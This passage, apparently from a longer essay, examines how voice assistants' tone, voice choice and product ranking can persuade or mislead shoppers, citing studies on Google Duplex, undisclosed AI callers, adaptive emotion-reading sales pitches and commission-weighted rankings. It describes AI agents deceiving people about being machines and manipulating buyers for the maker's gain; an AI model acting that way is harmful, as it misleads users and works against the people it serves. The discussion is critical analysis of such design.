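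Human sellers also choose their tone, and few people object when a shop assistant sounds cheerful. This comparison supports ordinary friendliness but not feigned expertise, which people resent in human sellers too. However, a shop assistant has one voice and a limited number of customers, whereas a company can test its voices on millions of people. Kuss and Leenes (2020), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, point out that each copy of a conversational agent can draw on what the whole system has learned from other conversations. Hardly anyone assumes that a car salesman is neutral or on the customer's side, but Kuss and Leenes cite an argument by Ian Kerr that people mistakenly assume this about online assistants.

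The best defence of choosing a voice because it persuades is that a pleasant voice can help people listen. One participant in Pias and colleagues' study said that a gloomy voice made it hard to concentrate on the recommendations. Several participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted clear articulation, and others complained that fast speech was harder to understand. These are opinions rather than tests of comprehension, but clarity very likely helps.

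If this defence rests on helping the cook understand, the clear voice should cover the prices and drawbacks as well as the benefits, which a seller may not welcome. Listeners in the chocolate experiment had trouble with the prices and not with the flavours, so a designer who cared about understanding would slow the voice down for "£12". Reading brand A clearly and rushing through brand B hinders understanding. Feldman (2024) describes both halves of this technique in *The Voice*. A lower pitch and slower pace can make a speaker seem credible, while a higher pitch, faster pace and some hesitation can make one seem unreliable.

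### When the tone misstates the facts

One way to judge a tone is to state what it suggests in a sentence and ask whether that sentence is true. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tone | What it suggests | Where it fits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | "You need to decide soon" | The delivery slot closes in five minutes | The warehouse is full and the price is not changing |
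| Certain | "There is good evidence for this" | A price taken from the shop's own listing | A guess about how well the tablets clean |
| Authoritative | "This comes from an expert" | The manufacturer's instructions on dosage | Health advice that nobody qualified has checked |

Smit Desai told Communications of the ACM that an agent designed as a doctor could give wrong information to people who trust it. A designer who gives such an agent a calm, expert voice implies that it is competent, even if the script never mentions a medical degree.

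Warmth is harder to translate into words. It may suggest no more than "hello", which is harmless, or it may suggest "this is the one to get" or "I'm on your side". If the speaker is warm about one brand and flat about the other, the cook will probably hear a preference, which is actually the maker's. Listeners also interpret enthusiasm differently, so the method works less well for warmth than for urgency and certainty, where the facts are easy to check.

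### Google Duplex and "deception by design"

A voice can fit its words and still mislead people about who is speaking. In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a feature of its assistant that phones restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings. Duplex said "um" and "hmmm", and timed its replies to match what the other person expected. Kuss and Leenes recount that the engineers in the audience cheered, while others found it disturbing. On 11 May, Mashable reported in a headline, cited in *Mirages* (2023), that Google would make Duplex disclose that it was a robot.

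Kuss and Leenes call this "deception by design" and argue that human-sounding agents are deceptive by definition. They worry that someone who thinks a person is calling will not expect the caller to have large stores of data or to adjust its replies by statistical calculation, and so will not think to be careful about what they say. They are most concerned about the person who picks up the phone. Google designed Duplex and the user chose to use it, but the receptionist did neither and probably knows the least about it.

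"By definition" goes too far, since an agent can sound human and still begin by saying that it is a machine. Kuss and Leenes's own examples allow for this. They call an agent persuasive when it introduces itself as a friend's assistant and asks for a free evening, and manipulative when it imitates the friend's voice for fraud. They conclude that one has to judge manipulation case by case, by how much control the agent exerts and how far it deliberately undermines the person's ability to decide. A Duplex call that books a table does little harm by that standard. The restaurant gets a customer, and the receptionist mainly loses the chance to decide whether to talk to a machine.

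A related charge is "dishonest anthropomorphism", which *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) describes as designing machines to give false signs of being human in order to exploit people's ingrained reactions. The standard example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger classify such cases and the harms they cause.

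Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks the term conflates two kinds of deception. A machine can appear to have a feeling or ability it lacks, or it can conceal one it has. The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to false appearances of feeling and says that simulated love is never love. Danaher replies that people also have to judge each other's feelings by behaviour. He thinks people are justified in treating a robot's care as genuine if its caring behaviour is complete and consistent. He regards concealment as much worse and calls it betrayal.

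Danaher's demand for consistency is useful even to readers who reject his view of machine feelings, which many will find hard to accept. A speaker that sounds caring and then steers the cook to more expensive, slightly worse tablets is inconsistent, and Danaher says a robot that acts against its user's interests in this way may be a false friend. The commission is also a concealed motive. He suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who courts a woman by writing love letters for a better-looking man. The maker similarly uses the speaker's voice to pursue its own interests.

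### What people know, and what a notice adds

An obvious reply, made by one of the practitioners Mildner and colleagues interviewed, is that people know they are talking to a machine. That is usually true of a smart speaker, but less convincing on the phone. The cook, for example, bought the speaker and plugged it in. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) cites research in which people distinguished humans from machines only about 60% of the time. They were typing, but a good synthetic voice on a phone line may be no easier to identify.

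Knowing that they are talking to a program does not stop people from reacting to it socially. Kuss and Leenes note that this was true of users of ELIZA, a typed chatbot from the 1960s. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021), a survey of voice assistant users, found that people behaved towards their devices in ways that resembled human relationships, and that this behaviour was related to how much they trusted the devices. Its discussion warns that companies could use this to manipulate people, but also says that a sociable assistant could help someone in a stressful situation or make learning more engaging. Facchini (2026) notes that some researchers think human-like agents may support autonomy, well-being and inclusion.

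People can react to a voice without being fooled by it, however. Feldman observes that people sometimes want a performance to play on their emotions, and that nobody wants a warning halfway through *Henry V*. Theatregoers know that the king is an actor and are moved anyway. But they bought a ticket for that purpose, whereas the cook only wanted tablets.

Marchegiani gives two tests for when a false belief undermines someone's autonomy. Under the first, it does if the person needs a true belief for their choice to match their intention, as when someone boards a train to Cambridge believing it is going to Oxford. Under the second, which comes from medical consent, it does if a reasonable person in that position would take the correct information into account. Marchegiani argues that mistaking a machine for a human can undermine autonomy under both tests. For example, someone may be patient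 with a support agent out of concern for its feelings, though it has none.

In a 2019 study of sales calls, which Marchegiani cites, Luo and colleagues found that software that did not identify itself sold as much as experienced human workers. When customers knew they were talking to a machine, sales fell by about 80%. Marchegiani infers that the customers who did not know had wrongly applied the norms of human conversation. The difference may also arise because people often hang up when they hear that a robot is calling. Either way, customers acted on the information. It would be odd for a company to withhold it for that reason and then say that it did not matter to them, even if the company considers their reaction a prejudice against competent software.

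The sponsorship labels in the book experiment had much less effect. One likely reason is that people who saw the labels still went through the whole sales conversation, while someone told at the start of a call that the caller is a machine can avoid the pitch. But a listener who hears "You are speaking to an automated assistant" still doesn't learn who pays, what the system knows about them, or why it sounds so pleased about brand A. By Marchegiani's second test, the maker should mention the commission too, because a reasonable cook would want to know about the £1.80.

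Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose four levels of human-like design:

- Level 0: the machine does not present itself as human-like.
- Level 1: it has human features but reminds people that it is a machine.
- Level 2: it speaks as though it had aims of its own, without reminders.
- Level 3: it claims emotions or a lasting self.

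They recommend level 1 for most uses and think level 2 needs a strong justification, such as better learning or health. A speaker that says "I found brand A for £12" without a reminder may already be at level 2, because they count the word "I" as a sign of that level. That seems strict, since few cooks would infer a mind from that sentence. "I love brand A" is different because it is a claim about a feeling, and a notice at the start of the conversation would not make it true.

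Some of Pias and colleagues' participants liked robotic voices because the sound itself reminded them that they were dealing with a machine. Unlike a statement at the start that the assistant is a machine, a slightly artificial voice lasts for the whole conversation.

### Principles for persuasive technology

Designers had principles for such choices long before voice agents became common. In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight for any technology meant to persuade:

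- Its intended outcome must not be one that would be unethical without the technology or the persuasion.
- Its creators' motives must not be ones that would be unethical behind ordinary persuasion.
- Its creators must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably predict.
- They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
- They must examine closely any design that passes personal information to others.
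- They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
- The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
- Its creators should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest treating these principles as risk factors, so that a design becomes more doubtful with each one it breaks. They do not condemn the wish to make money. In their view, someone who wants to help the family farm by urging a stranger to eat vegetables has a fairly neutral motive, so the method and outcome matter more. The speaker's method is a problem because its maker has not disclosed why brand A gets the better voice, and the secrecy protects a commission rather than an ethical goal.

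The last principle is their golden rule, which they support with John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing who one will be. Steering a sale to brand A gives the maker £1.35 and costs the cook £3. Someone with an equal chance of being either would lose about 83p on average and might also end up with the worse tablets, so they would not agree to it.

Taken literally, though, the golden rule is weaker than this. A designer who is happy to pay £3 more for a familiar brand would consent to be persuaded of brand A, and so would satisfy the rule. The rule also concerns what people are persuaded of, but it needs to cover the method too, because someone might accept being persuaded to try brand A but object to a voice tuned to sell it.

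The philosopher Andreas Spahn treated persuasive technology as a form of communication. He drew on discourse ethics, associated with Jürgen Habermas, in which people who want to reach an understanding owe each other truth, sincerity and reasons. By this standard, the speaker's enthusiasm should be sincere, at least in the sense that it reflects a real judgement about which tablets suit the cook. *Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* objects that most persuasive technology offers no reasons, so discourse ethics applies to only a few strategies. It applies better to a voice agent than to most persuasive technology, because the agent can explain itself in speech. But the objection still holds for the agent's tone, because the cook can hardly argue with a warm voice the way they could dispute a claim about price.

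In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn also distinguish trust in a technology from trust in the people who make and deploy it. The cook may have good grounds to trust the prices the speaker gives but none to trust its maker's reasons for choosing the voice.

Smids, in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, asks instead whether the change in behaviour is voluntary, which depends on whether the person acts intentionally and is free from outside control. Smids counts a technology as manipulative if it controls users through influences they are unaware of and cannot control. The cook means to buy tablets, and a voice that shifts a few choices in a hundred hardly controls anyone, so the warm voice might pass. This seems too generous, because the maker would be using an influence that cooks don't notice, and the only excuse would be that its effect is small.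 Smids's test is more useful for strong pressure, such as an agent that keeps pressing after the user has refused.

### Persuasion for the user's own good

Not all persuasive technology is used to sell things. *Persuasive Technologies and the Right to Mental Liberty* mentions displays that show drivers green leaves to encourage them to save fuel, and apps that help people exercise or stop drinking. These differ from the speaker's sales voice because drivers can learn something about their own driving from the leaves, and someone who downloads an app to stop drinking has asked to be persuaded.

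Consent of this kind makes a warm or insistent voice much easier to defend. A runner who signs up for a talking coach presumably wants encouragement and would be disappointed by a flat recital of distances. Babel and colleagues offer "I believe in you! Keep going!" as a possible use of level 2. It is literally false, but most runners would hear it as encouragement. Babel and colleagues worry about what happens when a user recognises the pretence, and about when to tell a child that a friendly learning tool is not a person. They also admit that research casts doubt on whether a robot can be a good tutor or companion while reminding people that it is only a machine.

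A good purpose does not justify misleading the user. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander discuss a scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, in the hope of preventing an eating disorder. They reject it because it misinforms her, and because she may distrust such devices once she finds out. The same principle applies to tone of voice. Suppose a household has asked the speaker to help it save electricity, and running the dishwasher after seven would save 20p. A friendly reminder is fine, but an alarmed voice would overstate the importance of the saving.

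It also matters who decides what is good for the user. Pias and colleagues use "healthy persuasion" to mean helping people make good decisions, but acknowledge that their study did not explore how persuasion differs from manipulation. They also hope that better voices will make people more comfortable buying things by voice. That comfort is good for shoppers only if the purchases are good for them, and a shopper's unease about spending money without seeing the product may be sensible.

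### Which reasons for the warmer voice survive?

The speaker's maker might say that the speaker reads brand A warmly because a warm voice is easier to follow over a running tap, or because customers enjoy it. Both are good reasons for a warm voice, but they apply equally to brand B, so they can't explain why the speaker reads the £9 option in a flat voice.

The maker might say that brand A's manufacturer has paid for the enthusiasm. In that case, the first sentence is an advert, and the speaker should announce it as one. Announcing the advert still does not excuse making the other brand sound worse.

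Or it might say that brand A is better for the environment. If so, the speaker should tell the cook, who can then decide whether that is worth £3. Some warmth would be reasonable if the cook had asked for help buying greener products, but the speaker would still have to give the information.

A difference in tone is easiest to justify when it follows the cook's needs. If someone always runs quick washes and brand A works much better on them, the speaker could sound a little keener on brand A, as a knowledgeable friend would, provided it would do the same for brand B if that were the better match. Swapping the commissions is a good check, as it was for omissions. If the speaker starts to sound keener on brand B when brand B starts paying £1.80, the commission was determining its tone.

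This cook would do slightly better with brand B and save £3. If either brand gets the warmer voice, it should be brand B.

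## Does letting users choose the voice protect them?

A customisable voice gives users some of the choices the maker would otherwise make, such as the speaker, tone or pace, and lets them change these later. Pias and colleagues want assistants to let people easily change the voice's tone, age and gender as a safeguard, and to give brief disclaimers. Dubiel and colleagues found signs that people favour meals read out by more natural voices, and suggest adjustable voice settings as a way to "curtail unintended sway". Zhang and colleagues would also let users adjust how emotional a voice sounds.

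No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who choose their assistant's voice are harder to influence than people who are assigned one, so the evidence on whether choice protects users is indirect.

### How a choice of voice might help

A setting could let people switch off a voice that bothers them. People who dislike false urgency, as many did in the Mandarin experiment, would presumably use that setting. But it would protect people only from tones they notice and dislike, and an exaggerated urgent voice made people less willing to buy anyway.

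Pias and colleagues mostly expect customisation to help by making people comfortable, so that they "enjoy shopping recommendations more". They also recommend it because it could increase trust in voice shopping and get people to do more of it. *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024) similarly recommends a range of tones to increase engagement. Its participants found neutral and positive tones more attractive than negative ones, which indirectly raised their trust, though the paper adds that an assistant also has to be accurate to earn genuine trust. Comfort is worth having, but users who enjoy recommendations are no harder to sell to, and may well be easier.

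A more promising idea is that letting the cook choose the voice stops the maker from switching to whichever one sells most of brand A. However, assistants' settings have mainly controlled who seems to be speaking. When Pias and colleagues described them in 2024, Alexa had one male and one female voice for each of a few accents, with an adjustable speed and a whisper mode. Google Assistant had 12 voices in various accents, and Siri had a few male and female ones. None offered much variety in age or tone. Amazon has since launched Alexa+, so the options may be different in late 2026.

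The maker still sets the prosody of each sentence, whichever voice the cook picks. A cook who selects a calm British voice may hear it describe brand A warmly and hurry through brand B.

### Choosing a voice one likes

Choosing a voice protects users only if they know which voices affect their decisions. People seem to be poor judges of this, so they are more likely to pick a voice they enjoy. Dubiel and colleagues suspect that this enjoyment is part of why a voice influences people, because those who like a voice may follow it without thinking much.

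Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that liking a voice can lead people to trust what it says, even when the content is manipulative. Men in their study tended to prefer friendly and young female voices, while women tended to prefer authoritative ones. The pattern held for 25 of the 36 participants, and the researchers point out that a manipulator could personalise the voice to match. With a settings menu, the manipulator would not have to guess, because a customer who selects the authoritative voice shows the company which tone they like.

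Some of Pias and colleagues' participants wanted a familiar or famous voice. One asked for Ellen DeGeneres, and another for actors such as Morgan Freeman, because older voices "feel warmer and trustworthy". They expected a familiar voice to make shopping feel comfortable and safe. But people get that feeling from films and television, and it has nothing to do with how well an assistant picks tablets. The experiment included no celebrity voices, so it cannot show whether they sell more. Still, even though the actor probably knows nothing about the tablets, an actor's voice saying "I found brand A for £12" sounds rather like an endorsement.

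Choosing a voice might also make people more attached to it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people dislike conflicts between their attitudes and their choices, so they tend to think better of things they have chosen. In *Can User Choice Alter Experimental Findings in Human-Computer Interaction?*, Lee, Jung and Nass weigh this theory against similarity attraction, the tendency to like those who resemble us, as an explanation of how people respond to synthetic speech. If dissonance matters here, the cook may be a little slower to find fault with a voice they picked.

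A few people choose a voice out of caution, such as the participants who liked robotic voices as a reminder that they were talking to a machine. Pias and colleagues also cite research in which some older adults wanted robots to seem like robots. These people have no suitable option if the menu contains only charming voices.

### Voices that resemble the listener

A company could also match the voice to the user. Pias and colleagues suggest aligning an assistant's personality with the user's, arguing that people like and trust a voice more when it resembles them. The evidence comes from people listening to speech, and it is stronger for accents than for personality.

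Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues, in *Similarity is More Important than Expertise*, played tourist tips about New York or Stockholm to 48 American and 48 Swedish students. The speakers were real people with American or Swedish accents, and the researchers invented the places in the tips so that nobody would know them. On a ten-point scale, Americans rated the information's value at 6.69 when the speaker was American and 6.08 when the speaker was Swedish. Swedes gave 6.35 to Swedish speakers and 5.96 to American ones. Yet participants generally recognised that the American speakers knew New York better and the Swedish speakers knew Stockholm better.

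The researchers conclude that similarity outweighs expertise, but they published these ratings with the two cities combined. The figures therefore don't show how Swedes rated an American's tips about New York, where similarity and expertise would conflict.

Dahlbäck and colleagues also describe an earlier study of an online shop, in which white American and Korean participants heard product descriptions in an American or a Korean accent. Participants rated the products as better when the accent matched their own ethnicity. But a matching accent does not always help. In *Impact of English Regional Accents on User Acceptance of Voice User Interfaces*, Niculescu, White and colleagues asked 64 Singaporeans to rate two virtual help-desk assistants, one with a Singaporean accent and one with a British accent. The researchers expected the local accent to make an assistant more acceptable, but the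 results went against this.

Early studies of matching a voice's personality to the user's were encouraging. *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021) summarises one in which extraverts using a bookselling website were more positive about an extraverted voice. In another, drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs.

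More recent results are weaker. For *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), Hackney, Zangari and colleagues cloned the voices of four people, an introvert and an extravert of each sex, and played them to 388 participants. Listeners could tell the introvert from the extravert when the voices were female, but not consistently when they were male. The study found only preliminary signs that matching the voice to the listener mattered. It also cites a 2023 study by Maxim and colleagues in which matching a virtual human's voice to the listener's extraversion had no effect on a mental health intervention.

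Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, then had 146 students listen to the same voices reading a five-minute passage about job burnout. More extraverted listeners tended to like the introverted voices more (a correlation of 0.28), the opposite of what we would expect if people prefer voices with personalities like their own. Listeners' extraversion was almost unrelated to how much they liked the extraverted voices (−0.02). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result may be a fluke. A clearer result was that listeners preferred the extraverted woman's voice to the introverted woman's, by 3.35 to 2.79 out of 5.

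The older studies may have found more because they created personality by adjusting a synthesiser's settings, which can exaggerate a trait. But the newer experiments used only one speaker for each combination of sex and personality, so listeners may have reacted to something else about that person's voice.

None of these experiments recorded what people bought. A familiar accent may be easier to understand, which is a good reason to offer one. If a similar voice affects the cook in any other way, it will probably make them more trusting, which would not protect them from being sold brand A.

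### Defaults and stereotypes

Voice settings can protect only the people who use them, and there seems to be no reliable published figure for how many people ever change an assistant's voice. In the earlier example, a better-selling voice earns the maker an extra £13,500 over a million orders. If one order in ten came from a user who had changed the voice, and the change removed the effect completely, the maker would still earn an extra £12,150. Unless most people change the voice, the maker's choice of default matters more than the option to change it.

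Companies have often made the default voice female, and listeners' prejudices affect how they respond to it. Times Higher Education's *Bypassing qwerty, PC gets flirty* recounts that German men rejected a car navigation system because they would not take directions from a woman's voice. A manufacturer that switches to a man's voice pleases these drivers and confirms their prejudice. Middle-aged men have been found to sound knowledgeable, so a shop could do the same by using a middle-aged man's voice to sell laptops and a young woman's voice to sell soap.

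Pias and colleagues warn against using their results in ways that perpetuate stereotypes. They would offer male, female and gender-ambiguous voices, though they acknowledge that many people have not yet taken to gender-ambiguous ones. Users may still choose on the basis of stereotypes, but letting them choose stops one company from making the same stereotyped choice for millions of households. During set-up, an assistant could play several voices in random order, with none selected in advance, so that even people who would never look for the settings page make a choice.

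### Voices that adapt to the listener

An adaptive voice changes automatically in response to the user or the situation. Some people would welcome this. One of Pias and colleagues' participants wanted an assistant that changed its tone depending on the product, but this would also suit a company that wanted to promote one brand over another. The researchers also recommend using a warm tone after the assistant has made a mistake. This might console the customer, but it could also protect the company from complaints. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were less likely to leave a bad review when the tone was more enthusiastic.

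Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, warns about a system that reads a person's reactions and keeps adjusting its sales pitch until they give in. What adapts is mainly the argument, though the tone could change as well. With the tablets, his four steps might go like this:

1. The speaker tries to influence the cook by saying, "I found brand A for £12. Shall I order it?"
2. It senses the reaction. The cook says "Twelve pounds?" in a doubtful voice.
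3. It adjusts its tactics. In a slower, more reassuring tone, it says that the price works out at only 30p a wash.
4. It repeats the process, trying something else if the cook still sounds doubtful.

Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and adjusts the heating until the house reaches a target. In the sales conversation, the agent measures the cook's reaction and adjusts its tactics. A homeowner sets the thermostat's target for their own benefit, but a company sets the target for the sales pitch.

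He also describes a slower process across many conversations. The system could record whether a person responds best to facts, emotional appeals or pressure on their insecurities, and so become better at persuading them.

Parts of this are clearly feasible. Any language model can respond to what someone has just said, and the models in the book experiment tailored their pitches to the reader in typed chat. Newer voice models can listen while they speak. Rosenberg's *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* notes that some models can now process sound directly and analyse emotion from a speaker's inflections. Hackney and colleagues cite research in which an agent matched its vocal rhythm to the user's in real time, which improved rapport.

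It is much less clear that reading emotions would lead to more sales. Rosenberg's papers contain no experiment on this. He cites a 2024 study in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If half of those who debated a human moved, that would correspond to about 64.5% of those who debated the AI. But the debates took place in text, and the study didn't compare an AI that reads emotions with one that doesn't, so it can't show what reading emotions adds. Rosenberg also points out that an AI has learned to bluff in a strategy game, but bluffing under fixed rules is very different from interpreting a cook's hesitation.

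Users' reactions are often ambiguous. A cook who goes quiet after hearing the price may be reluctant to buy, or may just be busy cooking. Rosenberg expects systems to read facial expressions and even pupil size, but that requires a camera, which many smart speakers don't have.

Learning what works on one person is also slow when the effect is small. Suppose a cook would accept 50% of offers in one voice and 55% in another. The system would need to make about 1,560 offers in each voice to detect that difference reliably from the cook's purchases alone, which would take 60 years at one offer a week. If one kind of argument worked 50% of the time and another 80%, about 36 offers with each would be enough, which would take less than a year and a half. Rosenberg's warning about learning people's weak points is therefore more plausible for arguments than for tones of voice, unless a company combines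 data from many similar customers.

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg suggests banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people to persuade them, for example by tracking emotion in their voices. In *Worried About AI?*, he would bar AI systems from using people's verbal and emotional reactions to target them. Elsewhere he suggests banning companies from storing data on which tactics work on each person.

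A ban on using customers' verbal reactions would have to depend on the purpose, because a helpful assistant should respond to the cook's "Twelve pounds?" by mentioning that brand B costs £9. Purposes are hard to check from outside. A ban on using the emotion in a customer's voice for sales would be easier to build into some systems. If an assistant turns speech into text before choosing its reply, the designer can pass on only the words. A single model that takes in sound directly is harder to restrict, because it receives the doubtful tone along with the words.

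Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, says that using AI to upsell customers "is not a societal threat", but that the same tactics would be far more dangerous in propaganda. That seems right about the scale of the harm, though a customer who pays £3 too much for tablets is still harmed.

### Four designs compared

Letting users choose the voice is only one way to limit what the maker can do with sound. The maker could also use a plain voice whenever money is involved, treat every option alike, or promise not to change the voice unless the user asks. The table shows how the maker could still sell more of brand A under each design.

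| Design | Give everyone the best-selling voice? | Read brand A more warmly than brand B? | Change tone when the cook hesitates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of voice | Only those who keep the default | Yes | Yes |
| Plain voice for all transactions | No | No | No |
| Same voice and delivery for every option | Yes | No | Only if it does so for both brands |
| No changes the user did not ask for | Yes, from the start | Only if shifts between sentences don't count as changes | No |

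The plain voice looks best in the table, and it would protect people who never open the settings. The assistant could use it only for purchases and keep the cook's favourite voice for recipes and timers. Like a separate voice for adverts, the switch would signal that something had changed. But a neutral voice can make a paid recommendation sound impartial. It can also bore listeners, as it did one of Pias and colleagues' participants, and a bored listener may miss the price.

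Equal treatment avoids this problem because the voice can be as lively as the cook likes, as long as it is equally lively about both brands. Dubiel and colleagues call for guidelines that would give all options "equitable vocal attributes". In practice, this would mean using the same speaker, pace, loudness and pitch range for each option. The option to say no should get the same treatment. Dubiel and colleagues warn that when customers want to cancel a subscription, a company could transfer them to an assistant with a less attractive voice.

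The number of voices also matters. In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* (Lee and Nass, 2004), 40 people listened to five positive reviews of a book. Those who heard five synthetic voices rated the book more highly than those who heard one voice read all five reviews, presumably because more people seemed to agree. A smart speaker that used five voices for brand A's reviews and one for brand B's would favor brand A, even if all the voices were equally pleasant.

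A ban on changing the voice unless the user asks would stop the maker from testing voices on customers without telling them, or adjusting the tone when someone hesitates. A request such as "say that again, slowly" would count as asking, and the ban would need exceptions for emergencies. It would not stop the agent from changing its arguments, which worries Rosenberg more.

The best combination for the cook is probably equal treatment of every option and no unrequested changes, because neither requires them to notice anything or find a menu. Free choice is still worth adding for people who find some voices easier to understand. Pias and colleagues suggest, for example, that older adults may prefer middle-aged voices, which tend to be slower.

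None of these designs reveals an option that the speaker leaves out. If it mentions only brand A, the cook has no second description to compare with the first, and could choose any voice on the menu without learning that brand B costs £9.

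## What safeguards should surround a purchase made by voice?

Whether the cook hears about brand B depends on how the software ranks the products before the speaker replies. The offer, the order, the payment and sometimes a refund follow, and at each step the speaker's maker can protect the customer or take advantage of them.

### Ranking the products

Suppose the software gives each brand a fit score between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the cook. Brand A gets 0.70 and brand B gets 0.80. If the maker wants commission to count too, it can add the commission to the score with a weight, w:

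score = fit + w × commission in pounds

Brand A then scores 0.70 + 1.80w, and brand B scores 0.80 + 0.45w. Brand A comes first if 1.35w is greater than 0.10, or w is greater than about 0.074.

| Weight on commission | Brand A | Brand B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.800 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.790 | 0.823 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.880 | 0.845 | A |

At a weight of 0.10, each pound of commission makes up for 0.10 of fit. Brand A's extra £1.35 therefore makes up for 0.135, more than its 0.10 shortfall in fit. A weight this small would rarely change the order of products that differ greatly in how well they suit the cook, but it matters when products are almost equally good, as dishwasher tablets often are.

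These fit scores leave out the price. If the software also subtracted 0.02 for each pound the cook pays, brand B's lead would grow from 0.10 to 0.16, and the commission weight would have to exceed about 0.119 for brand A to win. Counting the price would give the cook some protection, but the maker could still raise the commission weight.

Charging every seller the same rate also helps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company could charge a 2% fee on sales generated through its "deep research" software, according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. At 2%, brand A would earn the maker 24p and brand B 18p, so the weight would have to exceed 1.67 to change the ranking. A percentage fee still earns the maker more on the more expensive product. A flat fee per order could not affect the ranking, because it would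 be the same for both brands, but it would still reward the maker for selling the cook something rather than nothing.

The simplest safeguard is to give commission zero weight in the ranking. This takes none of the cook's time, but the maker gives up some income and may try to recover it elsewhere, for example through a subscription. Commission can also still affect the ranking through past orders. If the software estimates fit from those orders, and an earlier ranking sold a lot of brand A, brand A will look like the one customers prefer. The maker would also have to stop choosing scripts by how much commission they earn.

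### Whose side is the agent on?

A trustee has a duty of loyalty, so they must not put their own gain ahead of the interests of the person they act for. A modest version of this duty for voice agents would prevent commission from affecting how they rank products, while a more demanding one would require them to look for the best deal, even at a rival shop.

An assistant that only answers questions about what one shop sells can fairly work for that shop, just as nobody expects a supermarket employee to send customers to a cheaper supermarket. This is harder to defend when the company presents the assistant as the customer's own. *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an Amazon vice president who calls Alexa "your personal shopping agent" and says that it works "on your behalf". People who hear that could reasonably expect Alexa not to favour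 brand A for an extra £1.35.

The case for loyalty also grows stronger as people hand over more of the decision. A cook can look after their own interests when they hear both prices, but not once they have told the software to keep the cupboard stocked.

Loyalty is harder to apply when what people want differs from what is good for them. If the cook orders a cake, a loyal agent could just order it, or it could mention the sugar. Most adults would probably prefer no comment. A workable duty would therefore be to carry out the person's request and not depart from it for the maker's profit.

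### Making the offer

The voice assistant should name an alternative, give both prices and say why it suggests one. It could say, "Brand B costs £9 and works better in hard water. Brand A costs £12." At 150 words a minute, this takes about six seconds, roughly four more than "I found brand A for £12."

The cook should be able to assess the reason. Someone with soft water can ignore the remark about hard water. "A top result" means only that the software ranked the product highly, which doesn't help the cook if commission affected the ranking.

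Alexa+ can already give much of this information when people ask for it. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* suggests asking about a product's reviews or warranty, or how it compares with another brand. On a screen, Amazon also offers side-by-side comparisons and up to a year of price history. But a cook who has not heard of brand B will not think to ask how it compares, so the assistant should include the comparison in its offer.

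Adding more options soon becomes a burden, because the listener has to remember them. Rijo writes that in Amazon's new service for shopping by text message, a reply has room for only a few products, and those get almost all the attention. Speech has room for even fewer, so two options seem a sensible default, with more for anyone who asks.

Consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to research reported by Broderick (2026) in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. But they don't learn what the assistant left out by rejecting a suggestion.

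### A reason to think again

Asking shoppers "Are you sure?" does little for them unless they also learn something new. Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, tested prompts that included a reason. Thirty students and staff at the University of Luxembourg (average age 28) each ordered three meals from a voice agent called Food Genie. A hidden researcher selected the agent's prerecorded synthetic-voice replies.

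In the first order, the agent asked at the end whether the person wanted to change anything. The other two orders came in random sequence. In one, the agent gave an uninvited warning that a dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether the person would like to reconsider. In the other, it offered feedback after the person had chosen all three courses. Everyone accepted and heard that a dish was high in salt.

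With both kinds of feedback, people listened to the menu again significantly more often than they had in the first order. After the uninvited warning, they also took about two-thirds of a second longer to answer. It is less clear whether they changed their orders. The paper's introduction reports more frequent changes, but a later passage says that people's curiosity did not lead them to change their selections. In interviews, 20 of the 30 said they had reconsidered, though they may still have kept the same dish.

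The order without feedback always came first, so people may have listened again more often in later orders because they had grown comfortable with the agent. The first order took 2 minutes and 16 seconds on average. The later orders, which included feedback, took 30 to 39 seconds longer even though practice should have made them quicker, so feedback lengthened an order by more than a fifth.

Eleven people also found the feedback patronising, and eight felt judged. People rated the agent's behaviour one point less appropriate on an 11-point scale when it gave an uninvited warning about the order than when it gave no feedback. When asked to choose, eleven people preferred that the agent ask permission before giving feedback, and nobody preferred uninvited feedback. Even so, about three-quarters considered the uninvited warning relevant.

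One participant felt guilty about ignoring advice from the agent because it sounded like a real person. Dubiel and colleagues warn that companies could exploit people's trust in such feedback. The speaker's line about the children's plates works much like the cholesterol warning, since it is a remark followed by a question about whether the cook is sure.

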